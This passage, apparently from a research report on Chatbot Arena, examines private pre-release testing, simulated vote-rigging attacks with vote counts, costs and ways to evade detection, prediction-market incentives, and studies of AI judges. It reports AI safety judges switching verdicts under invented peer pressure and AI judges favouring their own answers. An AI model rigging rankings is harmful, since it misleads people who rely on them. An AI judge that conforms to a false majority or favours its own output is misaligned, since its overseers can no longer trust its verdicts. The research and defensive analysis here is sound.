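| Disclose which models have left the site | A public list records all models retired from battles | Yes, in principle |

Arena may not have fully met even the last demand, because Singh and colleagues also wanted the list to include models that Arena has almost stopped showing.

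Arena made the opportunity more equal by stating that all developers may test several versions. But a large company has more versions to test than a small one, and each test gives it more user prompts. A limit of three versions would reduce both advantages. With 3,000 votes per copy, the highest score among three identical copies is on average about 5 points too high, compared with 13 points among 27 copies.

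Arena's first response to the demand for full publication was that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest test result. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this doesn't address the problem, because if a developer releases whichever version scored highest, the published score is its highest test result.

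Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as testing a model anonymously before its release. Publishing the scores after the release would preserve that anonymity, although developers might test less if everyone could eventually see their failures. Willison suggested a footnote for each leading model giving the number of versions its developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. Readers could estimate the luck in a new score from the number alone, but they would need the other scores to see how much the versions differed, and so how much the developer gained by choosing the one Arena's voters liked best.

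## Can outsiders change a ranking with false votes?

Someone who casts false votes decides in advance which model should win, whereas a developer who tests many versions of a model still depends on voters' honest preferences. In simulations using copies of Arena's past votes, a few hundred to a few thousand false votes moved models up or down the ranking when no defences were in place. No operator of an AI ranking appears to have confirmed vote fraud on its live site.

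### Votes for one model

Because Arena hides the models' names, an attacker first has to recognise the answers of the model they want to promote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, whose authors include Google researchers and members of Arena's team, estimated how much voting the attack would then take. The researchers used about 1.67 million past votes from some 477,000 users. They assumed that software could recognise the target model with 95% accuracy, and that the attacker voted only when the software detected it.

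| Change in rank | False votes | Battles needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|
| From second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| From fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From first to second (votes against the leader) | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of battles is much larger because any one model rarely appears. If 129 models appeared equally often, each would take part in 2/129 of battles, or 1.55%. Low-ranked models were easier to move, partly because they had fewer genuine votes. The model in 129th place had 2,443, compared with 47,703 for the model in fifth place.

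An attacker would probably cast more votes than the table shows. The simulation assumes that the software misidentifies 5% of other models' answers as the target's. In 10,000 battles, the target would appear in about 155, but the software would also misidentify almost 1,000 of the nearly 20,000 answers in the other battles. The published vote counts equal only about 1.5% of the battles, so they seem to leave out votes cast because of these errors.

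### Why votes on other models matter

A vote can help a model that isn't in the battle, because the Bradley-Terry model calculates all the scores together. In an invented example, a rival is in first place and the target is in second. Each has had 100 battles against a third model, M, and none against the other. The target won 51 of its battles and lost 49.

| | Rival's record against M | Rival's score | Target's score | M's score |
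|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 52–48 | 1,014 | 1,007 | 1,000 |
| After five false votes for M | 52–53 | 997 | 1,007 | 1,000 |

The five votes put the target in first place by lowering the rival's score. Indirect votes can also raise the target's own score. If M gained wins against other models, the target's score would rise along with M's, because the target's roughly even record against M would then be against a higher-rated model.

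Elections can have the same weakness. Fleisig and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry rankings behave like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. Under the Borda count, a candidate's supporters can hurt the main rival by ranking them last, below candidates they like even less. Researchers have documented such tactics in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some elections.

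Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured the effect with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They compared an attacker who votes only in the target's battles with one who uses every battle. The next table gives the average gain for six models, most of them far from the top:

| Battles | Voting only when the target appears | Voting in every battle |
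|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 place | 5 places |
| 20,000 | 5 places | 10 places |
| 50,000 | 13 places | 21 to 22 places |

In 20,000 battles, the target model would appear about 310 times. Voting only in those 310 battles raised it five places, while voting in all 20,000 raised it ten, so an indirect vote, cast in a battle without the target, is worth far less than a direct one. Indirect votes are still useful to an attacker, who would otherwise gain nothing from those battles. Even when the target never appeared, 20,000 indirect votes raised it five or six places.

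Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can be enough to raise a model's rank. This is most plausible for models in the crowded middle of the ranking. When they tested 22 other models, including several near the top, 20,000 votes raised a model's rank by only about two places on average. The fifth-place model rose one place, and the fourth-place model did not move. Fleisig and colleagues ran similar simulations on a smaller set of votes and found that the easiest models to promote had many competitors just above them.

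All these simulations assume that the attacker can identify the models. Min and colleagues trained software to tell 25 models apart, and it was right about 79% of the time on answers to new questions. Fleisig and colleagues used simpler methods, which identified proprietary models only 40% to 50% of the time. Mistakes reduced the gain in the study by Min and colleagues, but voting in every battle still gained four to six places when the models in half of the battles were unidentified.

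### Honest votes on chosen questions

An outsider can also influence the ranking without casting false votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated people who vote honestly but ask only the kind of question that suits the model they support. They grouped about 100,000 Arena votes by language. For each of 55 models, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added as many as 10,000 copies of battles in that language. Some models rose by as much as 15 places. Reka Core, for example, went from 33rd to 18th with extra battles in Hungarian.

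Software that detects dishonest votes wouldn't flag these votes, because each one reflects a real preference. A surge in Hungarian questions would be visible, but it could also come from new Hungarian users. When the researchers grouped questions by features such as creativity and mathematics instead of by language, models still rose by up to 14 places.

The researchers suggest giving each group of questions equal weight in the scores, so that adding Hungarian prompts would not increase Hungarian's total weight. But if a language with 20 battles counted as much as English, each vote in it would count far more than an English vote, and a few false votes could distort the scores more than they can now. Arena would have to set a minimum group size or limit the weight of small groups.

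### How many votes would it take now?

Arena has far more votes than it did when these studies began, but they are divided among many rankings. Fleisig and colleagues report more than 5 million votes in the text ranking and describe the code and search rankings as close in size to their own set of about 100,000. In their tests, the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of genuine votes. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes out of 100,000, which would correspond to about 100,000 out of 5 million.

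By the same rule, moving a model from fifth to first with direct votes would now take about 9,400 votes instead of 3,127. The number of battles an attacker needs to cast those votes depends on how many models are active. If there are still about 38 active public models, as Singh and colleagues counted in spring 2025, and all are equally common, each appears in 5.3% of battles instead of 1.55%. The attacker would then need about 178,000 battles, slightly fewer than in the original simulation. Arena gives new and leading models extra battles, which could reduce that number further.

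The total for the whole ranking also matters less than the number of votes on the model itself. Suppose a model has won half of its battles against opponents of equal strength, whose scores stay fixed. The number of false wins that would add *d* points to its score is

false votes = (genuine votes / 2) × (10^(d/400) − 1)

| Genuine votes on the model | False votes that add 10 points |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 89 |
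| 10,000 | 296 |
| 100,000 | 2,963 |

A new model near the top is therefore much easier to move than an established one, even in a ranking with millions of votes. If two leading models were 2 points apart and the second had 20,000 votes, about 116 false votes would close the gap. These calculations assume Arena counts every false vote and no genuine ones arrive in the meantime. In simulations by Min and colleagues, 100,000 new genuine votes reduced the attacker's gain by about one place on average.

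### What do defences add?

Without defences, the main expense is collecting sample answers to train the software that recognises the target. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts this at no more than $440 and expresses the full cost as

total cost = accounts × price per account + battles × price per battle + recognition software

Suppose Arena allowed each account 100 battles and, to use invented prices, an account cost $1 and solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated programs) cost a fifth of a cent. Moving a model from fifth to first, which takes 206,000 battles, would then require 2,060 accounts, and the total cost would rise from $440 to about $2,900. Doing this by hand would take much longer, and the attacker would have to replace any account Arena blocked.

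| Defence | How it raises the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Login through an email address, phone number or social media account | Each false account needs its own credentials | People may vote differently, or not at all, when they are no longer anonymous |
| Limit on votes per account | The attacker needs more accounts | A strict limit also excludes enthusiastic honest voters |
| CAPTCHA for each vote | The attacker pays for each battle | Paid services can solve CAPTCHAs automatically |
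| Ignoring repeated prompts | The attacker can't keep using questions that reveal the target | Software can recognise models from answers to new questions |
| Blocking unusual voters | The attacker loses accounts and their votes | An attacker can imitate ordinary voters |
| Discarding surprising results | Some false votes have no effect | Honest surprises disappear too |

Ignoring repeated prompts looks like the most expensive obstacle for an attacker, but the attacker might need to pay for software training only once. Min and colleagues found that their software worked almost as well on questions it had not seen during training. If the attacker had to train new software for every question, at about $2.20 each, 206,000 battles would cost more than $450,000.

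Blocking unusual voters works well against a careless attacker. In one test, Min and colleagues suspended anyone who declined to vote in 100 battles in a row. This removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared. Another method flags users whose votes differ so much from the usual pattern that they would be very unlikely to come from an honest voter. In battles without the target, it caught people who voted at random but not those who followed the public ranking. An attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain.

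Arena could make imitation harder by adding small random errors to the scores it publishes. It could then detect anyone who copied the altered ranking. Larger errors made more attackers detectable but also put more models in the wrong order.

Min and colleagues also tried discarding upsets, meaning votes against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning. This cut the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. But the filter could seriously misrepresent honest voters. If a model really wins 75% of its battles against another, its new losses to that model would be discarded, and its lead would grow even though voters' preferences hadn't changed.

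Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the calculation so that wins by low-ranked models count for less. With this change, adding ten copies of another model could raise a model by at most eight places instead of 15, but the average possible gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. They have not yet tested the change against false votes.

In August 2024, the researchers told Arena about the first attack. Arena already used bot detection, limits on voting and checks for malicious users, and it began adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA. Arena's policy of April 2026 doesn't mention any of these measures. Keeping the details secret may help Arena catch attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from estimating what an attack would cost today. Even with every defence in place, a wealthy attacker could pay many real people to vote.

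### Who would benefit?

A developer has a motive to promote its own model and is in the best position to do so. It can keep a record of the answers its model sends to Arena and check whether an answer on the site matches one of them. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer with experience of preventing online abuse, argues that Arena could not detect this. Arena could still notice unusual votes, even if it couldn't see how the voters had recognised the model.

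Prediction markets give people with no connection to a developer a reason to cheat. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet on events, including which model or company will lead Arena's text ranking on a given day. Castle, a security company that sells protection against bots, warns in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* that traders could profit by inflating a public ranking.

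The 2025 trading volumes come from Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November* and *Will OpenAI have the top AI model at the end of December*. The 2026 volumes come from Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January*, a page that also lists trades in other markets.

| Bet | Volume |
|---|---|
| xAI leads at the end of November 2025 | $514,000 |
| OpenAI leads at the end of December 2025 | $139,000 |
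| Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking is the best model on June 13, 2026 | $141,000 |
| Anthropic leads at the end of June 2026 | $1.97 million |

The November market had 1,302 traders and the December market had 676. Volume is the total value of all trades, so it can count the same money several times. The most an attacker could win is much less than the volume, because other traders must be willing to bet against them at a good price.

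The two 2025 markets had slightly different rules, so the same votes could produce a different winner and change who got paid. Both markets used the table as it stood at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month and broke ties alphabetically by company name. But the November market used scores without the style adjustment, while the December market used scores with it.

DeFi Rate reports that Kalshi will check the ranking at 10 a.m. on December 31, 2026, and pay out on a named model. Polymarket will check at noon and pay out on the company, so a bet on Google wins if any eligible Google model is first. If the lead changed between the two checks, the sites could pay out on different companies.

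A fixed deadline also makes false votes more useful. A developer who wants lasting publicity has to keep a model at the top while genuine votes dilute the false ones. A trader only needs the model to lead at the moment of the check, and may not care if Arena finds and removes the votes a week later.

### Trading on inside information

Traders can also profit unfairly without affecting any votes. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew describes a group of accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The bets raised suspicions that the traders had private information, but votes on Arena can't change a release date.

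The same problem exists outside AI. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026) describes, for example, bets on how many restaurants a chain will have, where employees may know the answer before the public does. On Arena, developers privately see the scores of their unreleased models, so an employee could know that a strong new model was about to enter the ranking. A well-timed bet on that model would look suspicious even if every vote for it was genuine.

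### Has anyone been caught?

Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking, in a statement included in the January 2025 version of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The researchers who studied false votes ran their simulations offline and did not try to change the live scores.

An anonymous internet user claims to have rigged Arena's votes with a script and made thousands of dollars by betting on the result. Arena replied that a simple script would not get past its defences and that it can discard false votes without the voter noticing. Nobody appears to have independently confirmed either account. Even if the user won the bets, the model they backed might have come first without the false votes.

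Goedecke also suspects that Arena would have little reason to publicise cheating by a developer, because Arena depends on developers for early access to their models. But Arena also depends on people trusting its rankings, and a developer who lost first place to a cheat would want Arena to act. Goedecke presents no evidence that any developer has cast false votes.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no fraud has occurred, since attackers who imitate ordinary voters are the hardest to find. Without confirmed cases, nobody can say whether or how much false votes have affected Arena's scores.

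### Fake stars on GitHub

There is much better evidence of fraud in an open count, the number of stars on a GitHub project. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and users can star a project to bookmark it or show that they like it. Visitors see the number of stars and may take it as a sign of quality. In *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), Hao He and colleagues searched the site's public records for stars that people had probably bought.

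Their software looked for accounts that did almost nothing except give out a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. It found about 4.5 million suspected fake stars, and the activity grew rapidly in 2024. Because the researchers inferred the fakes from behaviour, some of these stars may have come from honest users, and more careful sellers may have escaped notice.

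Most of the suspected fake stars promoted short-lived malware projects disguised as pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency trading tools. The projects' owners needed to look trustworthy only until someone downloaded the code. Similarly, a trader needs a model to lead only until the market settles.

Other projects seem to have bought stars to attract genuine users. The purchased stars helped them gain real stars for less than two months, but hurt the projects after that. This resembles the self-correction in the Music Lab, where false download counts boosted songs but the best songs later recovered. The comparison is limited because the researchers did not assign fake stars at random, and projects that buy stars may be less able to keep people's interest.

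## Do AI judges follow the crowd more than people do?

AI models now do some of the judging that only human voters used to do. Arena's AutoEval gives a new model a score before anyone has voted on it, and researchers often use models such as GPT-4o to compare other models' answers. AI judges might herd as people do if they are shown one another's verdicts, and they might all make the same mistake even when they judge separately.

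### The Music Lab with AI models

Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, each in its own set of worlds. They ran every model as 12,960 agents, for a total of 168,480. Each agent played a person of a particular age, gender, country and musical taste.

The agents judged 48 new songs that the researchers had generated with Suno, an AI music program, so that no model's training data could include the songs' popularity. Each agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without hearing the music, and decided which of the four to recommend to others.

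| Worlds for each model | Agents per world | What each agent saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 independent world | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| 8 worlds with counts | 720 | Titles in random order, with earlier agents' recommendations |
| 8 worlds with counts and an ordered list | 720 | The same counts, with the most recommended song at the top |

The counts started at zero and rose with each recommendation. Agents saw them both when they picked titles and when they read the lyrics.

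The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far the choices in a world with counts moved away from independent choices:

D = the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) over all songs

Here *p* is a song's share of the recommendations in the world with counts, and *q* is its share in the independent world. If every song has the same share in both, D is zero. If two songs each get half of the recommendations in the independent world but split them 80–20 when counts are visible, D is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or 0.19. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's total before calculating D, because a song with no recommendations in the independent world could otherwise make D infinite.

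With counts alone, the AI models' average divergence was about nine times that of people in the original Music Lab. With the ordered list, it was about four times the human figure. The ordered list raised the AI average by 65%, so the human figure must have nearly quadrupled.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were much less affected than the other models. The next table covers the worlds that had an ordered list. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages that Hashemi and colleagues report.

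| Measure | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from independent choices | About 0.3 | About 0.5 | 1.62 |
| Unpredictability between worlds | 0.013 | About 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Increase in inequality (Gini) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with independent shares | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the first 30 and everyone later | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

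Models with higher scores on a general test of ability also diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 in these worlds. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as much as people did. The choices of Gemma's first 30 agents predicted the later shares almost perfectly (correlation 0.998), but the independent shares correlated only weakly with the shares in these worlds (0.118).

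The first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the choices of the 1,440 agents in the independent world did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models when agents saw only the counts, and for all 13 when they saw the ordered list. Later agents probably followed the early counts, because without social influence the 1,440 independent agents should have been a better guide than any group of 30. A high correlation between early and late choices would not show this by itself, since agents that run on the same model have similar tastes. Thirty agents could also make up to 120 recommendations, whereas the first 30 people in a Music Lab world downloaded only about 40 songs.

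Unlike the human worlds, the AI worlds showed little self-correction. Some moved towards independent taste and others away from it, and the average change with the ordered list was close to zero. The AI worlds were long enough for a fair comparison, since 720 agents could make up to 2,880 recommendations, compared with roughly 1,000 downloads in a human world. But they may have been too short to reveal a very slow correction, which Hashemi and colleagues don't rule out.

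When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence with the ordered list fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell only from 0.024 to 0.020. Making the models' answers less random did not reduce either measure on average.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark because the two experiments differed. People listened to recordings by real bands and could try as many songs as they liked. The AI agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four songs. If the lyrics gave the agents less to judge by than the recordings gave people, the agents had more reason to rely on the counts.

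The tasks also differed, since Music Lab visitors downloaded songs for themselves while the agents decided what to recommend to others. Someone choosing a song for strangers has good reason to consider what other people have recommended, even if they would ignore it when choosing for themselves. Part of the AI models' extra divergence may therefore be a reasonable response to their task.

Layout matters most for the nine-to-one figure. People looking at the Music Lab's grid could easily overlook most of the numbers, whereas the AI agents received all 48 titles and counts in one text list.

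The layouts were more alike with the ordered list, but people and models reacted differently to position. Even without counts, people favoured the top of the list, while most of the models chose about equally from every position. Some of the human divergence with the ordered list therefore probably came from people picking whatever was at the top. If so, the four-to-one figure understates how much more the models followed the counts.

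Each AI population also consisted of one model playing hundreds of characters. If that model tends to trust high counts, all 720 agents in a world probably share the tendency. A human crowd is more likely to include some people who ignore the counts and keep trying unpopular songs. These results don't show how a mix of different models, or of models and people, would behave.

For the strongest models, the answer depends on the measure. With the ordered list, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people, and reasoning models as a group had a smaller increase in inequality. With counts alone, however, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people.

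Some of these comparisons make the models look less prone to herding for unrelated reasons. Even without counts, the models concentrated their choices on fewer songs than people did, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 compared with 0.19. When some songs are clearly more popular from the start, song shares are more likely to correlate across worlds, and inequality has less room to grow.

The experiment did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The trend suggests that they would herd less on this task, but on a harder task they might be less confident in their own judgement and copy more.

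### A false majority in a panel of judges

AI judges can also see other judges' opinions directly. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested this with six small and medium-sized open-weight models that classified content as safe or unsafe. Developers sometimes combine several such judges into a panel so that the majority can overrule one judge's mistake.

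Each judge classified an item alone, then classified it again after reading a message in which six named "peers" gave the wrong answer. In a control condition, the six peers abstained. The researchers wrote all the peers' lines, so the judges never saw one another's real verdicts.

One harmless item was a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six judges called it safe when they answered alone, but unsafe after the peers called it unsafe. The next table shows how often the judges wrongly flagged harmless items across six datasets. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six judges did.

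| What the judges saw | Average judge | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers who called it unsafe | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The panel reduced false alarms in the first two conditions but increased them in the third, because majority voting magnifies whatever most of the judges do. If each of six independent judges had an 87.5% chance of flagging an item, at least four would flag it 97% of the time. The actual rate was higher because some judges flagged almost everything after reading the message, and four such judges were enough to decide the result.

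In a smaller test with four of the models and two of the datasets, a single wrong peer raised the share of AI judges that switched their verdicts from safe to unsafe by about 12 percentage points. With six wrong peers, 96% switched.

When the peers disagreed with a judge's verdict, the judge switched 75% of the time if they said "unsafe" but only 17% of the time if they said "safe". If the judges were simply copying their peers, the two rates would be equal. The models may have learned that missing something dangerous is worse than raising a false alarm, in which case the peers' message worked partly as a warning. A judge comparing two chatbots' answers has no obviously safer choice, so the 75% figure can't be applied to rankings.

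The control condition also shows that something besides the peers' opinions influenced the judges. The share of harmless items they flagged was 20 percentage points higher after six peers abstained than when they judged alone, even though no peer had suggested an answer. The message with the wrong answer also differed from the control message in both wording and verdict. Hu and Qu therefore measured the effect of the whole message, not of social pressure alone.

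The experiment did not test people, so it can't establish whether AI judges conform more than humans do. Asch's results aren't a fair comparison, because his participants judged the lengths of lines with actors in the room. The models also differed from one another. Qwen2.5-32B changed its verdicts little in either direction, and the proprietary models' responses varied widely.

### Does an invented majority count as a crowd?

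*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of 576 simulations of social behaviour with AI models, objects to experiments that simply tell a model what others chose. One of its six principles is that agents should react to what other agents have actually done, or to an environment that other agents have shaped. A researcher who writes "10 others chose A" into a prompt is testing how one model answers one question, and the model's answer cannot change what the others supposedly chose.

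Hu and Qu's experiment doesn't meet this standard, and they openly say that they invented the peers. Their result still matters for a developer whose judges all read the same summary or discussion before voting, because a misleading summary could have the same effect as the experiment's message. The objection applies more strongly to the idea that a panel would reach such a mistake through its own discussion. If six judges each independently flagged 36.4% of harmless items, all six would flag the same harmless item only about once in 430. Real judges' errors overlap, so a false majority would arise more often than that, but the experiment supplied one every time.

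The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues does meet the standard, because the agents' own recommendations produced the counts. It is therefore better evidence that an AI crowd can mislead itself.

Both experiments may also conflict with another of the review's principles, that models should not be able to tell what a simulation is testing. The review asked six recent models to guess the purpose of each simulation from its instructions, and they were right in 65.2% of cases. The Music Lab is a famous study, and a model that recognised the design might have followed the counts because it knew that people had done so, or it might have resisted them. When five well-known simulations were repeated for the review under stricter conditions, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed. Hashemi and colleagues' experiment was not one of the cases the review describes.

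### Judges that prefer their own answers

AI judges can also agree on a wrong answer without seeing anyone else's opinion. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on September 30, 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the model would choose its own in 68%. Against the same opponents, its rating would be about 200 points higher if it were based only on the model's own verdicts instead of human votes.

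A model might prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that this was hard to check in earlier studies because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. Arena's comparison with human votes helps, since people judge the same models and should also notice better answers. But the comparison uses human preference as the standard, and an AI judge might disagree with voters because it detected a factual error they missed.

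The medical judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* favoured their own answers even when those answers were among the weakest, so better quality can't explain the preference.

Other research suggests that self-preference is less widespread than it seems. A judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't solve the problem, and might have chosen the same wrong answer from any other model. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues used a better baseline, and only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested judges from three model families for favouritism and found none. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations, well within chance, and it went against the judges' own family.

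Self-preference is a model's bias toward its own answers, whereas herding is a response to other judges' votes. Either can make judges agree. If ten copies of a model all vote for that model's own answer, the result is 10–0 even if no copy has access to the others' votes. Changing the voting order would probably not change that result, but with herding, a different first vote could change the winner.

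Parallel worlds can distinguish herding from shared bias, because a shared bias favours the same songs in every world, while herding on early choices favours different songs in different worlds. In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, a typical song's share differed by only 0.3 percentage points between two independent groups of 720 agents running on the same model. When agents saw counts and an ordered list, the average difference between worlds was 2.4 points. The small difference between the independent groups means that a model's preferences are stable, but a judge with a strong bias towards its own answers would be just as stable.

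### Separate verdicts and visible verdicts

Judges that vote separately can't herd, but adding more of them removes only the errors they don't share. When the six judges in Hu and Qu's panel answered alone, their majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items. The rate would have been 8.6% if their errors had been independent, but several judges got the same items wrong. Ten copies of one model would probably help even less than six different models.

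AutoEval's reward model grades each answer separately, so earlier verdicts on that answer can't influence it. It also doesn't write answers, so it can't favour its own. It can still inherit voters' biases. Arena says the model predicts people's votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5, which is a reason to prefer it for a ranking meant to reflect what people like.

If each judge sees earlier verdicts, the order of voting matters and agreement becomes weaker evidence, as in an information cascade. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this in scientific peer review, using AI agents that see earlier recommendations and recommend papers instead of songs. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for AI rankings, in which judges would compare models' answers after seeing earlier judges' votes.

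## How could herding on a leaderboard be measured and reduced?

To measure herding on Arena, researchers would have to compare votes by otherwise similar people who knew different things about the ranking. Arena could show the leaderboard to only some voters, or run several leaderboards at once. Outsiders can't change what visitors see, but they can compare votes from before and after Arena lists a model, or early and late votes on the same pair of models.

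### Showing the leaderboard to half the voters

Arena could show the leaderboard to a random group of visitors before they vote and hide it from the rest. Both groups would vote in ordinary blind battles. If the group that saw the leaderboard chose the higher-ranked model more often, the leaderboard would be the likely cause, because visitors were assigned to the groups at random.

The smaller the effect, the more votes the test needs. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. For win rates near one-half, that requires

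votes per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (shift in win rate)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single vote, and the 2 is there because chance affects both groups.

| Shift in win rate | Shift in Arena score | Votes per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 21 points | 4,400 |
| 2 percentage points | 14 points | 9,800 |
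| 1 percentage point | 7 points | 39,000 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 3.5 points | 157,000 |

A shift of one percentage point would occur if, for example, 5% of voters recognised the higher-ranked model and seeing the leaderboard made them 20 percentage points more likely to choose it.

The 39,000 is a minimum because it includes only votes that pick a winner. Such votes made up 63.9% of those Chen and colleagues studied, so each group would need about 61,000 votes in all. Votes from the same person also tend to be alike, and the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in that study. Arena would therefore have to assign people, rather than individual votes, to groups, and might need to limit how many votes it used from each person.

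Votes within one conversation aren't independent either. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, explains that if a visitor asks a follow-up question after voting, both new models receive the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes were the first in their conversation. Using only these first votes would raise the required sample to about 88,000 votes per group.

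Arena could collect that many battles quickly. In August 2024, it recorded as many as 7,500 a day, enough to finish the test in a little over three weeks, and it has grown a great deal since. But if voters knew only which model was in first place, only battles with that model would be informative. If that model appeared in one battle in 20, the test would take 20 times as long.

The leaderboard might influence votes even if the test found no effect, because people in the group that didn't see it may already know the ranking from the news. The test would then measure only the effect of a reminder. A positive result could also mislead if some visitors left after reading the leaderboard, because the remaining voters in the two groups might then differ. Arena could check for this by comparing the share of each group that voted.

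Arena could also show each visitor one of two genuine leaderboards, with or without the style adjustment, when the two have different models in first place. If visitors favoured whichever model led the leaderboard they saw, they would be responding to its rank and not just its name.

### Running several leaderboards at once

The Music Lab's parallel worlds could also be used to test AI model rankings. Arena would divide its visitors at random into groups, each with a leaderboard based only on that group's votes. If the rankings differed between groups by more than chance could explain, earlier votes would be influencing later ones. This test would detect influence that builds up over months, which a single comparison of two groups could miss.

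Dividing the votes among groups makes every score less precise. A model with 40,000 votes has a margin of error of at least 3.4 points. If eight groups cast 5,000 votes each, the margin in each group is 9.6 points, and the model's scores in any two groups will differ by 5.5 points on average by chance. To measure how much scores vary without a leaderboard, Arena would need some groups that didn't see one.

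The number of leaderboards matters as well as the number of voters, because each leaderboard shows only one way the voting could have gone. Abeliuk and colleagues ran four parallel worlds for each of four page designs in their experiment with science stories. They calculated that confirming the smaller differences between designs would take 16 worlds per design in one case and 50 in another. If a model's 40,000 votes were split across 50 leaderboards, it would have only 800 on each, fewer than Arena requires to list it.

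Visitors could also learn about other groups' leaderboards from friends or news reports, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the path dependence. Because every group would judge the same models, the experiment couldn't show how the ranking affects what developers build.

### Comparing votes before and after a listing

A new model collects votes before Arena publishes its score. If published ranks sway voters, a model with a high rank should win more often against the same opponents after publication than before, and a model with a disappointing rank should win less often.

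A single model rarely has enough early votes for researchers to detect a small shift in its win rate after it is listed on the leaderboard. With 3,000 votes before the listing and 3,000 after, they could reliably detect a shift of 3.6 percentage points, or about 25 points of Arena score. To detect a shift of one percentage point, they would have to combine the votes for about 13 such models.

A launch can also change votes for reasons unrelated to rank. Chen and colleagues measured how often voters rejected both answers from pairs of unchanged models. The rate rose by 5.0 percentage points around the arrival of one new top model, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and fell by 1.3 points around the arrival of another, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. A launch can bring new visitors with different questions, and the model itself may change at about the same time, as Claude Fable 5 apparently did.

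If researchers study only models that enter near the top, some of those models will have had lucky early votes. Their win rates will tend to fall afterwards, which could hide a gain from herding.

Arena could reduce these problems by choosing the listing date at random, for instance one, two or three weeks after a model has enough votes, so that the listing no longer coincides with the launch. AutoEval makes the comparison harder because Arena can now publish a predicted score before anyone has voted.

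### Comparing early and late votes on the same pair

Chen and colleagues have come closest to this test, with 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, whereas it should have grown if voters had increasingly favoured highly ranked models. Within the margin of error, the share could have changed by up to 1.9 percentage points in either direction over the 7.4 months they studied, which is about 15 points of Arena score at the stronger model's usual win rate. Herding can't have grown much during that time, but it could have grown enough to matter between two closely matched leaders.

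The result also doesn't rule out herding that stayed constant. If 5% of voters always chose the higher-ranked model, that model would get the same boost in early and late votes, and the trend would still be flat. Chen and colleagues set out to study voters' standards, not herding. Unlike the half-against-half test on the Music Lab data, their comparison has no group that never saw a ranking.

Researchers could look for herding in pairs of unchanged models that swapped places on the leaderboard. If the model that moved ahead then began to win more of their battles, voters might be following the published order. But if the swap came from the votes themselves, a change in taste could explain both the swap and the later wins. Swaps caused by changes to Arena's scoring method would be better cases, since those changes can move a model up or down without any change in how people vote.

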